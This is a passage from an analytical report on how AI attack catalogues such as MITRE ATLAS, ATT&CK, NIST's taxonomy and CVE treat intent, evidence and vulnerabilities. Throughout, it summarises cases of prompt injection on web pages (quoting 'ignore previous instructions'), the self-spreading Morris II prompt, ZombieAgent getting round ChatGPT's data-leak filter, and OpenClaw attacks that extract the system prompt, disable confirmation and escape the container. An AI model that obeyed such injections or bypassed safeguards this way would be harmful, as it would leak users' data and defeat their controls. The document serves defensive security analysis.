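Microsoft's rule that an attack must work on the latest version suits a company deciding what to repair, but a catalogue also has to record attacks that no longer work. In April 2026, Microsoft researchers told Anthropic that a malicious comment on GitHub could make its Claude Code tool reveal a secret key. Anthropic blocked the attack six days later, on 5 May. If an editor had tried it on the new version in June, it should have failed, but that would not have been a reason to doubt the report. When a model runs only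 on its vendor's servers, outsiders may be unable to test the old version, so the original logs and version number may be the only evidence left.

Random variation makes it hard to tell whether an update has stopped an attack. Suppose an injection worked in 3 of 10 tries before the update and in none of 10 afterwards. The Wilson intervals for the success rate are 11% to 60% before and 0% to 28% after, so they overlap. If the update had made no difference, three successes in twenty tries would all fall in the first ten about 11% of the time. The top of the second interval would drop to 11% only after about 30 failures in a row.

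A fix may also block one version of an attack and leave others open. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses that contained a user's data, because attackers could use them to send the data out. Researchers at the security company Radware got around this with an attack called ZombieAgent, which gave ChatGPT a list of ready-made addresses, one for each character. According to MITRE, ChatGPT then leaked the data by opening the address for each character in the data. Someone who had retested only the original method would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

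## Whether the attacker was aiming at the model

An attack can exploit what a model learned without anyone having planned it that way. Suppose a detector gives an uncertain score to a phishing page with a blurred bank logo. At least three situations would leave the same entry in the detector's log:

- The phisher was targeting the model. He knew that it reads logos and blurred this one to mislead it.
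- He was trying to get past any filter. He blurs every logo because it tends to help, and doesn't care whether the software learned from data or follows hand-written rules.
- He was deceiving people, and the model's error was incidental. He copied a poor picture of the logo and never thought about filters.

MITRE's 2020 conditions for contributors don't mention the attacker's aim, so all three could qualify. Whether they should qualify depends partly on how often anyone can tell them apart.

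### The phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether criminals use adversarial examples of the kind researchers study. Researchers often compute these from the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would change the output. The team first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six, so they turned to a security company that sells a phishing detector.

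The detector combines several image classifiers, with separate ones for tasks such as matching logos to companies and finding input forms. It produces a score for how likely a page is to be phishing, blocks or allows the page accordingly, and refers uncertain cases to human analysts. The team selected pages as follows:

1. They took the logs for July 2022 and kept to the 40 domains that phishers imitated most.
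2. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain.
3. Two of the authors went through screenshots of these, asking whether each could be an adversarial example. They stopped at 100, after viewing 4,600.
4. They then studied the 100 pages closely to find out what had confused the detector.

The pages they passed over were simply unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo. The 100 they kept showed these alterations:

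| Alteration | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in the logo changed | 25 |
| Logo blurred | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Logo stretched | 11 |
| Duplicate forms, or a grid of forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Login wording disguised, as in "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several alterations. Most of these need only an image editor. Blurring, cropping and stretching stop software from reading the company's name, and phishers have used such tricks for decades.

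Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers do try to evade detectors of this kind, with some success, and that the attackers' simple methods are unlikely to involve computing gradients. They didn't claim to be certain, because it is extremely difficult to tell a computed alteration from an educated guess, and they thought the only way to be sure would be to ask the attacker.

The way the pages were chosen also limits the conclusion. A page that fooled the detector completely, as the best adversarial examples should, would have received a confident "harmless" score and never reached the analysts. Because the pages were then chosen by eye, the study could also have missed alterations too small to see. It is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that they rarely use computed ones.

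A phisher who uses a simple trick may still be aiming at the model. The same paper describes a 2021 competition in which contestants altered the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, to fool seven machine-learning detectors. Everyone taking part was aiming at a model. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors but gave this up because it needed too many queries. They won by using their expertise to rework the pages' code.

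Apruzzese later helped test some of the 100 pages on people. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots to 470 participants, who knew the study was about phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among legitimate ones. The other half saw pages altered in the laboratory and some of 28 pages from the 2022 collection. Participants recognised 63% of the 2022 pages as phishing, compared with 51% of the ordinary phishing pages.

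A phisher who is thinking only about people has no reason to make his page less convincing, so an alteration that loses him victims suggests that he had a filter in mind. The comparison is rough, though, because the ordinary pages came from a dataset released in 2018. Some of these phishers may also just have been careless, since 22% of the comments that Yuan and colleagues coded for the 2022 pages mentioned problems with the text and only 9% mentioned the logo.

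Yuan and colleagues also write that the company's detector had over 9,000 false negatives in a month. That figure appears to be the 9,174 uncertain inputs, and an uncertain score is not the same as a missed attack. The later study focuses on whether an altered page still fools people rather than whether it fools the detector, but it doesn't resolve whether the attackers were aiming at the model. The study acknowledges uncertainty about which alterations the real attackers made.

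### Invisible systems

The phishers would have found it hard to aim at this detector because it was what Apruzzese and colleagues call an invisible system, one that the people it judges can't readily see at work. To learn how the detector had classified his page, a phisher would have had to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. If it never appeared, he still wouldn't know whether he had fooled the model or the list was slow to update.

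Facebook's spam defences are another example. Their four layers check whether a script is acting, whether the account got its access legitimately, whether the account behaves like a spammer's, and whether the content breaks the rules. The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are used mostly in the last layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

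The attacker has to try many things, such as a new account, slower posting and a retouched picture. An editor who sees only the retouched picture could easily record it as an attack on an image classifier.

Attackers can aim at a model they can't see. Any spammer can guess that Facebook uses machine learning, and Apruzzese and colleagues assume in their scenario that the spammer knows this. When the model is hidden, it is harder for attackers to find out what works, and harder for anyone else to tell from their changes what they were aiming at.

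### Tay

The attackers' aim is clear in the Tay case, but the mechanism is in doubt. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24 and withdrew it within 24 hours because of its offensive tweets. MITRE records that ordinary users had coordinated "with the intent of defacing" Tay. They used no technical method beyond talking to it.

According to MITRE, Tay trained on its conversations, so the users poisoned the model by feeding it abuse. Raff and colleagues also write that Tay learned on the fly. The timing fits, since the trouble came within a day of the users' campaign. MITRE also cites a Microsoft blog post and an article in *IEEE Spectrum*. But its entry includes no comparison of the model before and after the campaign, which would be needed to show that training had changed it.

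The rival account is that Tay had a function for repeating whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", and that users dictated many of the worst tweets. Exchanges from 2016 in which Tay's words copy the user's support this account. Copying explains those tweets without any learning, but it can't explain offensive replies that nobody dictated. Each account could be true of different tweets. Microsoft could probably settle this by counting the offensive tweets in its logs that repeated a user's words.

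If most of them did, and the function was hand-written, then the attack on Tay was deliberate but involved little or no poisoning. An editor could still record it as an attack on a chatbot, but would have to change the technique listed.

Raff and colleagues, who argue that most companies don't need robust models, call the attack on Tay "non-adversarial from a ML perspective" because ordinary people carried it out by hand. They reserve "adversarial" for attackers who use machine learning to find a model's weaknesses. This criterion concerns only the attackers' method, so it doesn't rule out that the users were aiming at the model.

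The same group includes a second case, in which Google's image classifier labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Treating this as an attack looks like a mistake, because a user came across the label in his own photo collection and nobody seems to have been trying to produce it. If editors ignore intent, they have no good way to separate this case from Tay.

### Prompt injection on public web pages

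A prompt injection is written to a model, so it often shows that the model was the target, which a blurred logo can't show. The wording "If you are an AI" leaves little doubt about the intended reader, but it doesn't show whether the author meant any harm. Several studies in 2026 tried to determine this.

The largest study is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases that suggest prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. Together, these searches found 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials, documentation and news about prompt injection.

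To remove these, two reviewers grouped similar matches and judged whether the text worked as an instruction to a model or only quoted or discussed one. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends with a page, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. This rule accounts for about half of the 15,387 injections they confirmed. Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of the confirmed injections, on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million.

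They then clustered the injections by meaning and labelled each cluster with one or more objectives, so the numbers below add up to more than the total. A host is roughly a website.

| Objective | Classed as | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading a model's output | Offensive | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Manipulating reputations, including search tricks | Offensive | 1,521 | 139 |
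| Extracting data | Offensive | 13 | 10 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | Defensive | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | Defensive | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | Underspecified | 2,632 | 121 |

The word "offensive" may not fit some of these injections. Of the 8,894 disruptive injections, 8,469 are requests for garbage output, such as a list of random numbers. Site operators placed 78% of all injections, and Khodayari and colleagues find that much of the disruption targets crawlers and scrapers. An owner who makes a scraper return random numbers may see this as protecting his content. Only 157 injections contained commands like those that delete files or databases.

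Which template looks more common also depends on whether we count pages or hosts. One template, which asks the model for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, which asks it to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appears on 1,019 pages and 1,018 hosts.

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results on 23 April 2026. Its staff searched for known phrases, used the Gemini model to classify the intent of each candidate and assess whether it was out of place in the document, and checked the results by hand. They sorted the findings into harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search-engine manipulation, attempts to deter AI agents, and two malicious categories, data theft and destruction.

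Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also seems to have classified injections as malicious based on their instructions, even when its researchers doubted that the author meant harm. Its example of data theft came from a website author running an experiment, and the researchers thought that most of the destructive commands were also experiments or pranks.

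*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, has the most explicit grades. It uses the company's own telemetry.

| Severity | Intent | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Playful or protective | Printing "cabbage" five million times; keeping scrapers out |
| Medium | Getting a preferred answer | Praise for a job candidate or a spa |
| High | Financial gain | Approval for a scam advertisement; forced payments |
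| Critical | Destruction or wide compromise | Deleting a database; leaking company contacts |

Unit 42 graded injections by intent because it had little information about which ones worked. But its scale combines what the writer wanted with how much damage the instruction could do, so a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database gets the top grade even if the writer meant it as a joke. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the intents in Unit 42's telemetry, while the 157 destructive commands in Khodayari and colleagues' collection are about 1% of the total. The two samples probably differ a good deal, and Unit 42 gives no totals, so nobody can work out how much of the gap is due to labelling.

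Unit 42's strongest evidence of malice is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, some with labels in the code such as "Layer 1". Few people would take that much trouble for a prank. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed advertisement checker.

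Unit 42's article opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. This notice would have met Khodayari and colleagues' test of working as an instruction to a model if one of their search phrases had matched it. Google would presumably have called it helpful guidance.

Researchers at the security company Forcepoint also looked for injections on live sites, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten of them. Forcepoint, like Google, found both harmless and malicious intent, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

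All these studies examined the content of web pages, not the traffic that reached any particular model. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections from their study on 13 models, asking each model to summarize the pages in four formats. The models obeyed the injections in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, in 8% of runs. Most of these injections therefore had little effect on the models they were clearly aimed at, while the phishing pages of 2022 did confuse a model, though they may not have been aimed at one.

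### Should a catalogue require intent?

One argument for requiring intent is that an attack needs an attacker. If intent weren't required, every misjudged photograph could be an entry. Intent also helps predict how someone will respond to a repair. Someone aiming at the model will look for another weakness, while a phisher who happened to use a bad picture won't notice the repair. A defender can reasonably treat the phisher's picture as an ordinary error and fix it with better training data. Finally, if editors admitted every phishing page that a detector misjudged, readers would greatly overestimate how many criminals are attacking models.

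One objection to requiring intent is that it is seldom visible. In the VirusTotal case, someone uploaded many variants of one ransomware file, and MITRE's early entry gives no motive. The uploader may have wanted to poison training data, or may only have been checking which variants antivirus products would recognise. A strict intent requirement would exclude this case. It would also bias the catalogue towards attacks by researchers, who, unlike criminals, publish their aims.

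A second objection is that the defender suffers the same loss whether or not the attacker was aiming at the model. A customer who types a password into a phishing page is no better off if the phisher blurred the logo by accident. Raff and colleagues point out that an attacker's success can cost far more than an ordinary mistake, but this does not answer the objection. A fraudster who gets past a bank's model by luck takes just as much money as one who planned to fool it, because the extra cost comes from the intent to steal.

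The objections seem strong enough to rule out intent as a condition of entry, but not as something to record. An editor could state the evidence for the attacker's aim separately from the harm:

| Case | Evidence of aim | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisement for glasses | Hidden text tells an AI reviewer to approve it | Aimed at a model |
| Tay | Users coordinated against the chatbot | Aimed at the chatbot, though perhaps not at its training |
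| Phishing page with a blurred logo | The blur hinders software that reads logos | Probably aimed at any filter |
| Phishing page with no logo | None | Unknown; perhaps only careless |
| VirusTotal uploads | A tool rewrote the code many times | Unknown |

These readings can change. If the police arrested the VirusTotal uploader and found notes about training data, the editor could revise the line about the attacker's aim without changing the rest of the entry.

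## Observed attacks and demonstrations as evidence

Most of the attackers in ATLAS are researchers or hired testers. In the July 2026 release, MITRE labels 50 of the 68 case studies as exercises and 18 as incidents. Someone studying what criminals and spies already do might discard the exercises, which make up almost three quarters of the catalogue, but would keep them to study what those attackers could do next. ATT&CK, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy each give demonstrations a different weight as evidence.

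### Three evidence policies

ATT&CK has the strictest policy. MITRE's *Contribute* page limits the catalogue to behaviour observed in real malicious attacks, which excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept, and behaviour seen only in red-team exercises. Contributors must supply references or other evidence that real adversaries have used the behaviour, and explain how it differs from existing ATT&CK techniques. The editors give priority to common behaviour with clear public references, so a real but rare attack may be left out. Some attacks involving AI evidently meet this standard, since MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026.

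ATLAS accepts both incidents and exercises as case studies. It can include a technique on even less evidence, because the lowest level of its evidence scale requires only academic research.

NIST based its draft taxonomy of 9 November 2026 on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts, and its own specialists' research. Vassilev and colleagues want to establish a common language for other standards, and they keep their terms consistent with those that researchers use. For that purpose, it matters little whether a criminal has ever tried an attack, because people who want to discuss it need a name for it either way.

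The ShadowRay campaign and the Morris II worm show how far apart the three policies are.

| Reference | ShadowRay: attackers hijacked clusters that run AI workloads | Morris II: researchers made a prompt that copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Included | Excluded by its evidence rule |
| ATLAS | Included, as an incident | Included, as an exercise |
| NIST's taxonomy | Outside the scope of the 2025 edition, which leaves out attacks on platforms | Covered as a type of attack, prompt injection |

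ATT&CK's rule excludes Morris II because no adversary has used it, while NIST left out attacks like ShadowRay because they don't exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. The first criterion concerns the strength of the evidence and the second concerns the part of the system under attack, so a catalogue's standard for one can be stricter than its standard for the other.

### Incidents and exercises

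Liaghati and Baker (2024) use the same two cases to explain ATLAS's labels. They define an incident as a malicious attack by an adversary, and an exercise as red teaming or a real-world demonstration.

Morris II is purely a demonstration. According to MITRE, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi first tested prompts on publicly available models to find injections that worked. They then emailed one to an assistant that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up stored documents relevant to a task and passes them to the model. The assistant stored the email with the others. When it later retrieved that email to draft a reply to someone else, the prompt made the model include personal data and a copy of the prompt in the reply.

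MITRE describes the target only as a "RAG-based e-mail assistant" and doesn't name a product or any customers. The case is good evidence that a prompt can spread between assistants built this way, but not that anyone has released such a worm. Radware's later ZombieAgent demonstration came closer to real use. It showed that a hijacked ChatGPT could collect addresses from the victim's mailbox and send the malicious prompt to them. This was also an exercise, so the evidence for self-spreading prompts has become stronger without any involvement from an adversary.

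The label "exercise" covers a wide range of evidence. In one case, researchers showed that an attacker could buy enough expired web domains to poison ten large training datasets. In another, Jamieson O'Reilly got 16 strangers to run his poisoned OpenClaw add-on.

The incidents are just as mixed, and some don't fit Liaghati and Baker's definition. The outsider who got into Clearview's code repository was a researcher, yet MITRE calls the case an incident. O'Reilly also found badly configured systems on the internet and obtained credentials from them, and MITRE calls that an exercise. The two cases don't appear to differ in a way that would justify different labels.

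ProKYC is a tool, sold to criminals, that forges identity documents and selfie videos to get past the checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges make on new customers. The security company Cato Networks found it on sale. MITRE classes the case as an incident. The seller is real and presumably malicious, but the entry describes how a criminal could use the tool and doesn't record an attack on a particular company.

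### Maturity levels

In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS added a second label, technique maturity, for the level of evidence behind a technique's use. It has three levels.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Someone has shown that the technique works "in a research or academic setting" |
| Demonstrated | Someone has shown that it is effective, either in a red-team exercise or by demonstrating it on "a realistic AI-enabled system" |
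| Realized | A threat actor has used it "in a real-world incident" targeting an AI-enabled system |

The label "realized" applies to a technique, whereas "incident" and "exercise" apply to a case study. PromptRiskDB marks the exploitation of public-facing applications as "realized" and lists O'Reilly's exercise with the exposed control panels under it. This doesn't mean that criminals attacked those panels, though a reader could easily conclude that they had. ShadowRay used the same technique and would be enough to justify the label.

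A single incident can raise a technique to the top level, so the label doesn't distinguish a technique that one criminal tried once from one that thousands use every day. The definitions also have no time limit, so a technique can stay "realized" long after attackers have stopped using it.

The levels also don't measure difficulty. MITRE rates searching preprint repositories for useful research as "demonstrated", but searching journals and conference proceedings as only "feasible", although attackers can read both. The ratings probably differ because, in one case study, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found the paper behind one of their exercises in a preprint repository.

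MITRE's technique records give the level but not the case that justifies it, which makes some levels hard to check. For example, MITRE classes acquiring public AI artefacts, such as models and training data, as "realized". One incident it maps to this technique is the Clearview leak, where the relevant step is that adversaries "could have" downloaded training data. Other incidents may support the level better, but a reader has to search the case studies to find them.

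### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE (2026) used both labels in a report on OpenClaw, which can complete tasks without constant supervision. The report came out on 9 February, 15 days after the first of the four attacks it covers.

| Case study | What was attacked | Attacker | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048, 25 January | Control panels that users had left open to the internet | Jamieson O'Reilly | Exercise |
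| AML.CS0049, 26 January | Users who installed an add-on, or "skill", from a public registry | Jamieson O'Reilly | Exercise |
| AML.CS0050, 1 February | OpenClaw's control software, through the user's browser | The security company DepthFirst | Exercise |
| AML.CS0051, 3 February | The language model, through a web page it read | The security company HiddenLayer | Exercise |

In the first case, O'Reilly used the search engine Shodan to look for the title of OpenClaw's control page. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* lists the steps that followed. The assistant's configuration file held unencrypted credentials, including keys for Anthropic's models and tokens for Telegram and Slack. O'Reilly also typed instructions to the assistant, which showed him its system prompt, the standing instructions that govern its behaviour. The entry also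 lists two steps he didn't take, copying private conversations and impersonating users. As with Clearview, only the words "could have" distinguish these from the steps that happened.

The poisoned add-on, O'Reilly's second attack, reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, according to MITRE's report, while the case study lists 16 users who downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. MITRE links the larger number to weaknesses in the registry that can create a false sense of trust, so O'Reilly seems to have inflated the download counter to make the add-on look popular. The count of 16 is the better measure of how many people he reached.

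DepthFirst's attack began when a user clicked a malicious link. A script in the user's browser stole an access token from OpenClaw's control page, then used it to turn off user confirmation. It also moved the assistant out of its container, the isolated environment meant to limit the damage it could do. The attacker could then run commands directly on the user's computer. None of this required fooling the model, so the attack would also have worked on an assistant running hand-written code instead of a model, if it had the same control software.

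HiddenLayer's researchers attacked OpenClaw's model with a prompt injection, placed in a web page, that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to control the model. The model silently ran a script, which added lasting instructions to future system prompts and let the attacker send further commands.

All four entries are exercises, and none records an attack by a malicious adversary. Yet the report calls them "critical incidents", and Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes of techniques "that adversaries rely on". Security staff often use "adversary" for anyone playing the attacker's part, and Sundar may have meant only that. But a reader who knew ATLAS's definitions would misunderstand what had happened.

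MITRE's report also proposes using the most frequent techniques to identify the most likely weaknesses, and it treats maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". Neither step seems justified here. Three parties produced all four demonstrations within ten days, so the frequencies reflect what those researchers chose to try, and the maturity levels have the problems described above.

The report's diagram of attack paths is more useful for finding steps that several attacks share, such as changing the assistant's configuration. Blocking a shared step would stop several attacks, no matter who carries them out.

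What counts as "realized" is also unclear. The report seems to rate prompt injection as only "demonstrated", but less than two months earlier MITRE had added an incident for Skynet, the malware prototype whose author hid a prompt injection in it. The literal definition of "realized" requires only that a threat actor used the technique, not that the attack succeeded. The editors may have wanted an attack that worked, or they may not have updated the rating.

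### The case for observed attacks only

No security team has time to defend against everything, so teams use catalogues to set priorities. Supporters of ATT&CK's policy can argue that teams should begin with what adversaries are doing, since those are the attacks causing losses. A demonstration shows what a skilled person managed to do, often with permission and no risk of arrest, but not that a criminal would find the same method worthwhile.

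ATLAS provides some support for this argument, since five of the 50 exercises come from a single security blog, Embrace the Red. All five concern assistants from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. That choice makes sense for a blogger who wants to warn many users, but it is little evidence of which products criminals prefer. If the blogger had been more interested in fraud detection, ATLAS might have included more exercises on that instead.

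The difference between exercises and incidents is clearest for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. ATLAS includes such exercises against Bing Chat, Bard, Slack AI, Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. But none of the 18 incidents involves a real adversary successfully hijacking someone's assistant this way. Skynet came closest, but its injection didn't work on the models researchers tested.

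The documented losses came from attacks other than prompt injection. Fraudsters got past identity checks in Shanghai and California, thieves used stolen credentials to run other people's language models, and someone published a malicious tool that copied its users' emails. A company that ranked dangers by number of ATLAS entries would put prompt injection near the top and might neglect attacks that have already cost people money.

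This is a strong argument for counting exercises and incidents separately, but a weaker one for leaving exercises out. A company should set priorities by the losses it can expect, and past attacks are only one guide to those. An assistant that gained access to its users' bank accounts last month has no history of attacks, but its owner would be unwise to wait for one before protecting it.

### What observation misses

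Even as a record of the present, a catalogue limited to observed attacks depends on someone noticing each attack and being willing to discuss it. In one ATLAS case, researchers at the security company Sysdig used Amazon's logs to analyse how thieves were running language models with stolen credentials. The phishing pages with altered logos also came to light through a detector's logs. Without these logs, neither case could have entered the catalogue in anything like its present form.

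Many users of AI assistants probably keep much poorer records. MITRE notes that OpenClaw stores text from web pages, users and add-ons in the same memory, without distinguishing between them. An owner who finds a malicious instruction there may have no way of telling where it came from. There is also no central provider to compare users' logs. If a criminal had published O'Reilly's add-on and kept quiet, the 16 people who ran it might never have found out, and ATT&CK's editors would have had nothing to cite.

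The people who report incidents are also a narrow group. Security companies reported eight of the 18 incidents in the MITRE data, and companies or projects reported six that involved their own products or services. No business reported being attacked through an AI product it had bought. Such attacks may be rare, or the victims may have kept quiet about them.

Differences in visibility can make the rarer of two techniques more likely to qualify as observed. Suppose criminals use one technique 10 times, and each use has a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that at least one use becomes public is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Suppose they use another technique 50 times, but it leaves so few traces that each use has a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that at least one becomes public is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The second technique is five times as common but less than half as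 likely to qualify for ATT&CK, or for the "realized" level in ATLAS.

The numbers are invented, but the problem does occur with attacks that resemble normal use. In one exercise, Check Point Research showed that malware could receive commands and send out stolen data through the web versions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot. A company monitoring its network would see an employee's computer visiting a popular AI service.

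A lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, and weakest for the attacks that are hardest to detect. This does not prove that criminals are secretly using every technique that researchers demonstrate.

### Warning before first use

Demonstrations can also give defenders time to prepare. In August 2023, a security researcher called threlfall_hax created accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real companies, and employees asked to join them. The researcher also showed that malware hidden in a model could give an attacker access to a company's systems. In 2025, ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that opened a connection for an attacker when loaded. By then, the danger was known and Hugging Face was scanning uploaded models for malicious code, but the attackers got past the scanner by corrupting their files.

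A warning can correctly predict where an attack will come from but be wrong about how it will work. In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on AI agents that use outside tools. It hid instructions in a tool's description, which made the agent hand over its user's credentials. Five months later, a tool that imitated software from the email company Postmark was found copying its users' emails. Its author had first published harmless versions until it was getting over 1,000 downloads a week. The malicious version added the attacker's address as a blind-copy recipient to every email, and it contained no hidden instructions for the model. Companies that had responded to the demonstration by vetting their tools might have stopped this attack, but filtering out suspicious instructions alone would have missed it.

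Some demonstrations also measure how many people an attack might reach, which victims' reports seldom do. Researchers noticed that ChatGPT recommended a software package, `huggingface-cli`, that didn't exist under that name in the public package index. They uploaded an empty package under the name and counted over 30,000 downloads. Some may have come from automated programs rather than people following ChatGPT's advice, so the number of potential victims is probably lower. The count still gave a rough idea of the attack's possible reach before any criminal had registered the name.

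The catalogue sometimes lists an attack too late to warn users of the affected product. Aim Security's EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot dates from May 2025, but MITRE added it to ATLAS in June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. By then the entry was of little use to Copilot's customers, although it could still help people building similar assistants. The argument for early warning therefore supports the quick report on OpenClaw better than it supports entries that appear a year late.

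### What labels leave to the reader

ATLAS handles the dispute by including both kinds of evidence and labelling them. Cunningham and Dotter report that users can now filter the matrix by technique maturity, to help them prioritise emerging or mature threats. Someone who agrees with ATT&CK's policy can show only the "realized" techniques, while someone designing a new assistant can include the rest. As a policy on what to admit, this seems better than exclusion, because entries that some readers ignore remain available to others.

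Selecting the techniques labeled "realized" doesn't produce a list of common attacks, or even of attacks that worked. Readers have to set their own priorities, often with less information than the editors have. A small company might reasonably decide to deal with every realized technique before any demonstrated one, and so spend its budget on an attack that happened once while ignoring a demonstrated flaw in a product it uses every day.

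Some techniques have moved from criminals to red teams, although the words "emerging" and "mature" also suggest the opposite order, from the laboratory to red teams and then to criminals. The Shanghai fraudsters began feeding false video to a face-recognition check in 2018, and iProov's red team demonstrated a more modern version, with swapped faces, in 2024.

MITRE could show the number of incidents behind each label, the date of the latest one, and whether the attack worked. ATLAS's data already links case studies to techniques, so much of this would be easy to produce. But the editors would first have to decide whether a researcher's visit to Clearview's repository, a forgery tool offered for sale, and a failed prompt injection should all count as real-world use.

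## How attacks differ from vulnerabilities, incidents and AI-assisted attacks

An attack is an action someone takes against a system. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product, and it can exist for years before anyone exploits it. An AI incident is a harm or near miss in which an AI system played a part, and it may have no attacker. In an AI-assisted attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target. Other organisations keep registers of vulnerabilities, AI incidents and AI-assisted attacks, and the same news report can supply material for all three.

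Editors who take candidates from these registers need to know what the people who keep them were checking for, because it usually wasn't whether someone had attacked a model.

### The CVE rules

Identifiers in CVE, the public list of software flaws, come from numbering authorities, organisations authorised to assign them in their own area. Many are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August. Under these rules, a product has a vulnerability if an attacker could use a weakness in it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability.

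An authority should assign an identifier to a vulnerability if it has reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists, the vulnerability is or will be public, and the product falls within the authority's area. Nobody needs to have exploited the vulnerability. Some attacks don't need a vulnerability at all. For example, a thief with a stolen password can copy a model from a product that has no known flaws.

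The maker of a product usually gets the first chance to assign an identifier to a flaw in it. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether a vulnerability exists and can tell another authority to assign the identifier. MITRE (2026), one authority of last resort, explains that such disputes are common when makers assign identifiers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. A company can therefore delay an identifier for a flaw in its own AI product but can't prevent one.

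Several of the rules affect machine learning, though only the first in this table mentions it.

| Rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The type of technology must not be the sole basis for a decision | No authority may refuse a number just because the product uses AI |
| Insecure default settings should normally count | Ray's missing permission check would probably qualify, though authorities may exempt well-documented defaults |
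| Getting past "inherently imperfect detection" normally should not count | Most evasion of spam filters and malware detectors gets no number |
| A product that someone has made malicious may count | A model with a planted backdoor could get a number |
| General-purpose malicious code must not count | Malware that uses a language model gets no number |
| An authority that can't decide after an honest effort should assign | Doubtful cases tend to get numbers |

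### Crafted inputs and the Proofpoint identifier

Researchers have shown many times that carefully altered inputs can fool trained models, but it is less clear whether this makes each such model a vulnerable product. The third rule bears on this old dispute.

In the Proofpoint attack, researchers copied an email filter's model and used the copy to write emails that scored well. The CVE record, CVE-2019-20634, describes how an attacker could do this by collecting the scores from email headers. Whether the flaw would qualify for an identifier under the current rules depends on how it is described. The rules exclude it if the flaw is that a clever sender can fool the filter, because that only makes the filter an imperfect detector. It seems better to describe the flaw as the product disclosing its scores to outsiders, which is a specific implementation mistake that the rules allow and that Proofpoint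 could fix without retraining anything. The existing identifier remains valid under either description, because changes to the rules don't apply to identifiers already assigned.

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) used a thought experiment to examine what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They followed the consequences through six stages of handling a flaw, from discovery and report intake to the final response. They considered assigning the identifier to the learning algorithm or to the "model object" that the algorithm produces.

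Whether a flaw belongs to the training method or to the trained model affects how many CVE identifiers it gets. Under the CVE counting rules, products that share vulnerable code must share one identifier, and other products should get separate ones. Suppose two companies train spam filters by the same method on different mail. If the flaw belongs to the method, one identifier covers both filters and perhaps thousands of other products. If it belongs to the model, each filter needs its own identifier, and a retrained version may need another. The CERT Coordination Center, where Spring and Householder worked, took an approach similar to the first in March 2020, when it published a vulnerability note about classifiers trained by gradient descent as a class.

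An identifier for the method or for the model is not much use to an administrator deciding whether to install an update. The method's identifier would apply before and after the update, and the model's could be out of date within a week. Spring and Householder nevertheless thought identifiers might help communication. Academic researchers knew about these flaws, but the people running the systems often didn't, and an identifier would have given both groups a shared name for the problem.

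### The case against numbering models

The chip maker NVIDIA, which also publishes AI software, argues against identifiers for models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions for any candidate:

1. Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem peculiar to this model, so that an identifier would help users to find and fix it?

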